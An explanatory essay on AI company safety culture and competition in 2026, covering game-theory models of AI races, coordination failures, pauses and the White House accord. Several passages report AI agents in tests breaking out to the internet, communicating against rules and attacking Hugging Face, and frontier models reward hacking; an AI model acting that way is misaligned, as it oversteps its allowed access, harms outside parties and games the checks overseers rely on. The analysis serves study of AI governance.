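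In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the practice had worked well for chatbots but gave too little protection against agents that act in the world. On his account, OpenAI kept the same habits while its products became more dangerous. At NASA, by contrast, engineers accepted more and more damage to a part whose job stayed the same. The result may be similar, but OpenAI would need a new standard, whereas NASA needed to return to its original one.

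Robinson wants frontier companies to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with enough backups that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Perrow might reply that a nuclear plant was his leading example of a system that backups could not make safe. Robinson's comparison is stronger as a reason to learn from those industries' history. Plants and airlines added many of their protections after accidents, and AI companies could adopt some of them before they have a comparable accident.

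OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Shortly before, it had halted its most advanced training for 11 days. But Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI reacts to problems as they emerge, and a pause after something has gone wrong does not answer that. A stronger reply would be that OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to find dangers before release. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the incident was a failure of testing more than of iterative deployment.

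Robinson saw the company's safety work up close, and he quit to press for change from outside. But he was one employee, and the incidents he cites in public were already known. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also thought he should perhaps have stayed to argue for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

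### How far the mechanisms explain the incident

The evidence supports the four mechanisms to very different degrees.

| Mechanism | Evidence from the Hugging Face incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | OpenAI resumed the tests a day after repairing the service, and Robinson describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next"; nobody has linked either decision in June or July to a deadline | Plausible |
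| False assurance from past success | Staff had seen agents misbehave in May and June without known harm to outsiders; OpenAI has not given the on-call staff's reasons | Plausible |
| Structural secrecy | OpenAI admits that its response leaders did not know what other staff had seen | Documented |
| Erosion of independent oversight | No outside body was monitoring these tests, and there is no sign that one ever had | Unsupported |

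Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI. Outsiders have recently gained access to OpenAI, however, though the danger they describe may still arise. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 and let the company redact non-public information. It also acknowledges that its judgement calls took account of a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be tactful.

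Familiarity with a problem may create false assurance, as the clean record can. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem present in all current frontier models. Staff who saw agents cheat every week might have taken the message board for one more example. That would resemble what happened with the O-rings, but it is only a guess about what staff were thinking.

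### Objections to the theory

Researchers usually study normalisation of deviance in organisations that have suffered a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and accept that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Hindsight adds to the problem, because after an accident an investigator can pick out the warnings that mattered from hundreds that did not. The on-call staff of 27 June, however, had to judge one alert without knowing what would follow.

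Nobody has counted the organisations that tolerated known faults and never had a disaster, or that noticed the drift and corrected it, so we can't tell how strongly ignored warnings predict disaster. Suppose 5% of organisations will have a disaster, and all of those have ignored warnings beforehand. If 80% of the others have ignored warnings too, then finding ignored warnings at a company raises the estimated chance of disaster there only from 5% to about 6%. If only 10% of the others have, the estimate rises to about 34%.

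The theory has had one informal test at NASA, which already knew about it. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This repeat of the pattern Vaughan described suggests that she had identified a real problem at NASA, and that her book had not been enough to fix it.

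Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test, before a disaster happens, whether companies are learning or normalising deviance. Companies that are learning should change their safety frameworks in response to new information about safety, while those normalising deviance should loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Anthropic's 2026 revisions loosened some rules and tightened others, so a researcher would need to classify many changes at several companies to find a pattern.

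AI is also a young field with few settled norms, so it is hard to say what counts as deviance. NASA had a written expectation that the O-rings would not erode. There is no comparable standard for how many warnings should stop a test of an AI agent. But this objection is weak for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had a clear norm that its agents should not reach the internet or talk to each other. Staff saw the agents break it at least twice before the break-in. If the on-call staff let the test continue because earlier episodes had done no harm, they did what NASA's engineers had done with the O-rings. If they had never heard of the May episode, the failure was in communication, and a shared incident log might have prevented it.

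## Competition between companies

Even a company with no faults in its judgement or routines would have to decide how fast to develop AI while its rivals continued their own work. Companies that all fear a catastrophe can still make one more likely, because a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals share the benefit.

### A race in which everyone fears disaster

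*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

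Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

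When *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest if it drops all its precautions and the strongest keeps all of its own. With an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams with the same enmity choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If the five teams halve their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to 60%, and if they reduce it to 0.2, they all choose complete safety. None of these teams underestimates the danger or is indifferent to it. Their enmity resembles the belief of some AI company staff that weakening their own company would give its power to someone worse.

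More information can make this race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team takes only the precautions it can take without losing its lead, so it takes almost none when the teams are closely matched. AI companies publish test scores for their new models, so each company knows roughly how capable its rivals' models are. But secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

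The model assumes that teams choose once, all at the same moment, and that every precaution slows them down. Real companies can watch each other and change their plans, and some safety work improves their products. The model shows that fear of disaster is not enough to prevent a dangerous race, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Two reasons to hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) presents a more detailed model that separates two reasons why a company might go too fast. The model has three equal companies in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Slower progress is usually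 safer in this model because it gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

Companies have two reasons to hurry. The first is that they are competing for commercial leadership. A company that finishes a year before a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one company's speed that falls on others. A company that waits a month makes all three companies safer, but it considers only the improvement in its own chance of survival.

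Gan measures danger by a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). In the main scenario, a company that waits a month loses 0.25% of the value of its stake because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. So it will wait only if its own delay lowers *H* by at least 0.0275. Each company contributes a third of the danger, so a month's delay by all three would have to lower *H* by three times as much, or about 0.083.

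A common rule that limits the speed of development at every competing company changes this calculation. If all three wait a month, none falls behind the others, and each loses only 0.25%. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers *H* by just 0.0025, about a thirty-third of the reduction that racing companies require.

At the racing speed, another month's delay by all three companies would raise their chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 27%. That gain is worth far more to each company than the 0.25% it would lose by waiting. None of them waits, though, because each would do better by keeping up its speed even if the other two waited.

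| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
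| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research, but the takeoff period is only about four times as long as in the three-company race, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By month 69, each company would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start.

### What Gan assumed and what Gan calculated

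The 18 months and the 75% for three racing companies are inputs that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The project offered the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would.

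The model therefore provides no evidence that companies will race this fast or that racing makes a catastrophe 75% likely. Gan calculated the 69 months and the 5.8% from those inputs and others, such as how quickly safety research reduces danger. The results estimate how much slower companies would go under a rule that served their joint interest, assuming they would otherwise race at this speed and the danger were this great.

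A common rule still helps a great deal if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, lowering that chance to 3.8%. But the contest for the prize then explains less of the haste. In the 75% scenario, removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while removing only the hazard externality lowers it to 33%. In the 25% scenario, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the difference on average.

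Gan can't make the model fit if the chance is below about 11.8%, because companies would then exceed the assumed racing speed even with no prize. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, but it covered all future AI, and the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

The companies in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Anthropic could not pay its bills for computing power if it used 95% of that power for research. The need for revenue might therefore slow a real race, but it could also speed one up if customers always bought the most capable AI model.

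Gan's common rule is the best one for the companies, but not necessarily for everyone else. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the public, which would be a reason to go even more slowly, and what customers would gain from better models, which would be a reason to go faster.

### When only one company holds back

Gan also calculated what happens if one of the three companies limits its capability research and the other two respond as they like.

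| Limit on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one company adopts it | Chance if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing power | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 5.8% |

Under the strictest limit, the restrained company achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The other two slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, because each has one less serious rival. But the restrained company would finish about four years after them, and by the model's formula, its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each could gain by secretly speeding up.

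Anthropic's reason for rewriting its safety policy was that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, one company's restraint always helps, though not very much. But the model's three companies are equally careful, whereas Anthropic claims to be more careful than its rivals. If that is true, a pause might let a company with weaker safeguards take the lead, which could cancel the model's gain of 18 percentage points. Gan's figures therefore don't refute Anthropic's argument, but they do provide a benchmark for it, because Anthropic would have to show that its absence from the frontier would do more harm than its restraint would prevent.

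### Audits that leave speed alone

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

Audits could still make the race less dangerous by getting companies to do more safety work. Gan raised the share of computing power that every company used for safety research from 5% to 25%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%. It would have fallen further, but the companies responded by increasing the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which left no computing power for customers. Adding a common rule on speed, with safety research still at 25%, lowered the chance to 4.1%.

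The effect is similar if audits make safety research more productive rather than larger. If companies learned 25% more from each month of research and kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would speed up because the work is safer, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

A fall from 75% to 53.6% would be a great achievement for any policy, so the model doesn't count against audits. It may even overstate the benefit of the accord, which, as Gan describes it, sets no minimum for safety spending. The model also can't show whether auditors would notice a failure like the one that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who could stop a training run would limit speed, so Gan's conclusion applies only to audits that don't limit a company's speed.

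The AI Futures Project suggests two possible binding limits. The government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they must publish, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, since they would be giving the results to their competitors. Alternatively, the government could allow companies to use an AI system in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

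Gan finds that companies would lose both reasons to hurry if they all immediately published their discoveries about capability, because no company could get ahead and all of them would bear the full danger of each advance. They would then voluntarily slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The finding that information makes a race more dangerous applies to a different case, in which teams learned how far ahead their rivals were but got none of their technology. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some work private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

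### One mistaken company is enough

Even if companies had no prize to compete for and cared only about the public, several companies would be more likely than one to release something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens when any member of a group can act alone and each makes its own judgment of the consequences.

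Suppose five companies have each developed a similar model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. In general, with *N* companies and an error rate of *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The risk arises even though no company in this example is greedy or biased towards release, because the most optimistic company determines whether such a model is released.

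Independent errors were an advantage in the earlier example of Anthropic's seven founders, who decided by majority. They would also help if the five companies voted, because the chance that three or more of them were wrong would be below 1%. But each company can release a model without its rivals' agreement. If all five relied on the same tests and made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10%, so shared errors reduce this risk. Real companies share some tests and outside assessors, so the true chance is probably between 10% and the figure for fully independent errors.

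Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a law or a vote, or demand more of themselves before acting. In one of their examples, a person who alone has the power to act should act whenever she estimates that the benefit is above zero. If four people have that power, each should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation above zero. An AI company could apply this on its own by treating its rivals' reluctance to release a similar model as evidence that it has missed something. In the five-company example, each company would have to reduce its error rate from 10% to about 2% to bring the combined risk down to 10%.

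An obvious objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret American papers about the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought this was wrong. A strict norm of conformity would also have silenced many of the whistleblowers discussed earlier. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote might include everyone affected, not only those able to act. Their argument is also stronger for model releases than for leaks about misconduct, because a company can usually release a model later but may be unable to recall one that others have copied.

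The same arithmetic applies to a pause that any one company can end. If five companies agree to stop, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the danger has passed, the chance that at least one restarts too early is again 41%. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but letting five labs each decide separately would be no better.

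### An experiment on racing

A company that releases a dangerous model by mistake may also prompt others to follow. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks have at some point allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival's risky choices.

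Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose whether to develop their technology in a Safe or an Unsafe way. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each, but if the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players couldn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

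Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round.

In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, she wins the race with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so her expected score is about 99. If both always choose Unsafe, each has an expected score of about 7. The players do best together by always choosing Safe, but either can gain by choosing Unsafe once.

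Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. The higher maximum risk may have had so little effect partly because one Unsafe move in nine rounds adds a risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group.

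The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people do respond to large differences in risk. But 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum, and the researchers recruited it later, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### How players reacted to each other

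The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They had not planned these analyses in advance, which makes it more likely that some of the patterns are due to chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move in the same round raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. However, in a statistical model that allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the factor was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

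The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113), and the two differed only in whether they accounted for the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Falling behind can therefore explain at most some of the Unsafe choices in the experiment.

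Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either and then copy the rival's last move. With strong competition between these strategies, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, starting Unsafe and then copying did best, and at 90%, starting Safe and then copying did. The simulation roughly reproduced the differences between the groups, but only after the researchers assumed much more randomness in how players chose. They also selected the strategies after seeing the data, so the match is not an independent test.

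### From online players to executives

The experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group who faced the same choices alone. A player's recklessness in the experiment could harm only that player, whereas the companies in Gan's model endanger each other and real companies endanger the public too. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt a stranger, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm themselves.

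Executives also differ from the participants, who earned £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of up to £5. Chief executives have far more to lose, take months over a decision and can consult lawyers and safety staff. They may also be unusually fond of competition, since people who dislike it rarely end up running such companies. These differences could make their reactions stronger or weaker than the participants', so we can't use the 1.8 to estimate how strongly executives react to each other.

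The tendency to follow a rival is more likely to carry over to AI companies than the size of the effect in the experiment. Following a rival doesn't require an unusual taste for risk, and people in other repeated games also tend to copy their partner's last move. But players in the experiment saw after each round whether their rival had been Safe or Unsafe, while an executive who sees a competitor release a model must guess how well it was tested. If she wrongly assumes it was tested poorly, she may cut her own testing in response.

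Players also couldn't talk, make an agreement or check whether the other person was keeping one. Executives can at least talk and make agreements, so the game may overstate how hard it is for them to keep choosing Safe.

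## Trust between companies and attempts to slow down together

Talks between executives can end a race only if each side would keep its promise when it expected the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would, because each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. In an assurance game, each player does best by matching the other, and both prefer slowing together to racing together, so each would keep a promise to slow down if it expected the other to. The three companies in Gan's model are in a prisoner's dilemma. Real companies may be in either game, depending on how their leaders value the outcomes and what they believe about each other.

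### One rivalry, two games

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how much one company's leaders value each outcome, counting both profit and danger. The rival's leaders value the outcomes the same way.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. The leaders should slow if they are sure the rival will slow, because 4 is more than 3, and race if they are sure it will race. Suppose they think it will slow with probability *p*. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

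If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down, however much the leaders trust their rival. Better relations between the companies would not help, but a penalty worth 2 for racing alone would restore the original game.

Suspicion can produce the same result as a prisoner's dilemma even when neither company is in one. Suppose both companies value racing alone at 3, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other values it at 5. A company that valued it at 5 would always race, so each puts *p*, the chance that the other slows down, at 60% at most. Both therefore race and get 2, when they could have got 4 by both slowing down. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that its suspicion was right.

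Distrust also makes being left behind seem worse. If the leaders think a careless rival would cause a disaster by winning, they might value slowing alone at −4 instead of 0, and would then slow only if *p* were above 86%. The required probability also rises with the number of rivals. If five rivals decide independently and any one of them racing would spoil the benefit of slowing, each must be at least 92% likely to slow, even in the original game.

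### How rivals misread each other

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no such difference overall, but found one for negative events. The difference is therefore most likely to appear in situations like companies judging each other's safety failures.

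Anthropic's reaction to the incidents of 2026 looks like an example. Some of its researchers first took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that their own approach was safer. But Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own agents' attacks were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. It later retreated from that letter, according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose complaints thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The different explanations may be partly fair, because OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet and Anthropic's did not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued against treating the break-in as one company's failure and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

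Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In an experiment from the 1980s, Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear weapons. When told the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80% when they were told it came from unnamed analysts, and to 44% when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of the drop may be sensible, since an opponent seldom proposes something that would hurt itself.

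OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately with Amodei's call for a slower pace, even though it came from a rival. Suspicion came mostly from others. President Trump hinted that the executives had ulterior motives, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). thezvi objected to how much state law the bill would have overridden, which is an objection to the bill's contents rather than reactive devaluation.

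Companies are also groups, and groups tend to compete harder than individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues' 2003 meta-analysis combined 130 comparisons from experiments such as prisoner's dilemma games. On average, groups playing against groups were about 0.77 standard deviations more competitive than individuals playing against individuals. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen group would be more competitive than a randomly chosen individual about 71% of the time. Researchers usually explain this by fear, because groups expect other groups to exploit them, and by greed, because members help each other justify selfish choices.

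The gap between individuals and groups was larger when the two sides could talk freely, probably because individuals use talk to build trust more than groups do. It was smaller when the opponent returned whatever treatment it received. So two management teams may gain less from a friendly meeting than from a series of steps that each can see the other take. However, the participants were mostly students playing for small sums, while companies have lawyers and reputations to consider.

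### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Early that month OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI began the experiment after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded, and that people inside the company saw the result as a victory in a commercial race. The episode shows that the companies watch each other closely enough to act on rumours. It is weaker evidence of recklessness, because trying to solve a mathematics problem need not have made anything less safe.

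Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

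He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, so the essay contained no promise to slow down alone.

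Altman pledged the same access. He had told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported giving outsiders access, Cyprus Mail reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should set its own pace, because liability for harm already gives it a strong reason to be careful. In the payoff table, liability would lower the value of racing, but it works least well for disasters large enough to bankrupt the company. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed the idea of a pause.

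The Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on Reuters, describes deep distrust between Altman and Amodei. It says this distrust was one practical obstacle for employees at both companies who wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. The site doesn't report what each man believed about the other, and a person can distrust a rival's honesty but still think the rival would slow down if that were in its interest.

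Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that the companies also feared antitrust law. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like one. Any company may slow down by itself, but the law is an obstacle to the mutual promise that an assurance game requires. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, also identifies antitrust law as an obstacle. Under its scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. In one version, only public pressure enforces the pauses. Amodei asks for government support to address the legal problem.

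Chinese companies were not party to any of this. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, so a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. One reason he rejects a full pause is the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger and that worries about China are a weaker objection to slowing down than Amodei suggests.

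### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

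The accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's second step. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

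CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and "will aim" to have a board committee review whether it has complied.

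### Words, offers and costly acts

A company gives up almost nothing by agreeing that AI should slow down, so one that intends to race can agree as easily as one that intends to slow down. Suppose a company's leaders think there is a 60% chance that a rival is sincere, meaning that it would slow down if others did. If 95% of sincere rivals and 90% of insincere ones would publicly agree to slow down, hearing the rival agree should raise the leaders' estimate only to 61%. Accepting a delay that hurts the rival is stronger evidence of sincerity. If half of sincere rivals and a fifth of insincere ones would accept such a delay, seeing the rival accept it should raise the estimate from 60% to 79%, which is above the two-thirds that the first game requires.

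By this standard, signing the accord is weak evidence of willingness to slow down. Zuckerberg and Huang signed it in the same month that one opposed coordination and the other dismissed a pause.

Altman's statement that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals was a conditional offer. It commits OpenAI to more than agreeing in principle would, without risking the worst outcome in the table, which is slowing down alone. Anthropic's safety policy similarly requires the company to delay a highly capable model if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. But two companies can make sincere conditional offers and still keep racing, because each is waiting for evidence about the other. For both to slow down, someone has to confirm that both conditions hold, or one company has to move first.

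Anthropic was the first company to slow down, though only modestly, when it delayed pre-training by six weeks in November. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei says it will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

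Earlier pauses are weaker evidence of willingness to cooperate, because the companies had urgent reasons of their own to stop. OpenAI's 11-day halt followed a security failure. Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks in the summer after its agents' attacks became known (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

| Company | What it or its leader promised, besides the accord | What it had done by early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
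|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-like access for evaluators; a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones | Admitted a team from METR; delayed pre-training | METR's published findings; the delay mostly rests on Anthropic's word |
| OpenAI | Employee-like access for evaluators; slowing alongside rivals | Halted its most advanced training for 11 days; signed four assessors on narrower terms | The assessors' reports, once they appear |
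| Google and xAI | Support for access by outsiders | Agreed dates for the accord's milestones | Whether they announce their controls by 31 December |
| Meta | To set its own pace | Agreed the same dates; disclosed a testing incident | The same announcement |
| Nvidia | Nothing on speed | Agreed the same dates | The same announcement |

Even Anthropic's delay is hard to verify from outside. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved its computers to the next phase, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible if the company were lying outright, but less plausible if the delay were real and happened to suit its schedule.

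METR is in the best position to settle such questions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have had hardware, office space and internal tools at Anthropic since October, and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reported in November, in an earlier project, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all progress for six weeks a year and still achieve about 1.8 times as much as the year before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show rivals how to go faster.

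OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's assessors cannot read its internal messages and may talk freely only to staff it has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the assessments to become deeper. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what a rival would most need to know before slowing down in return.

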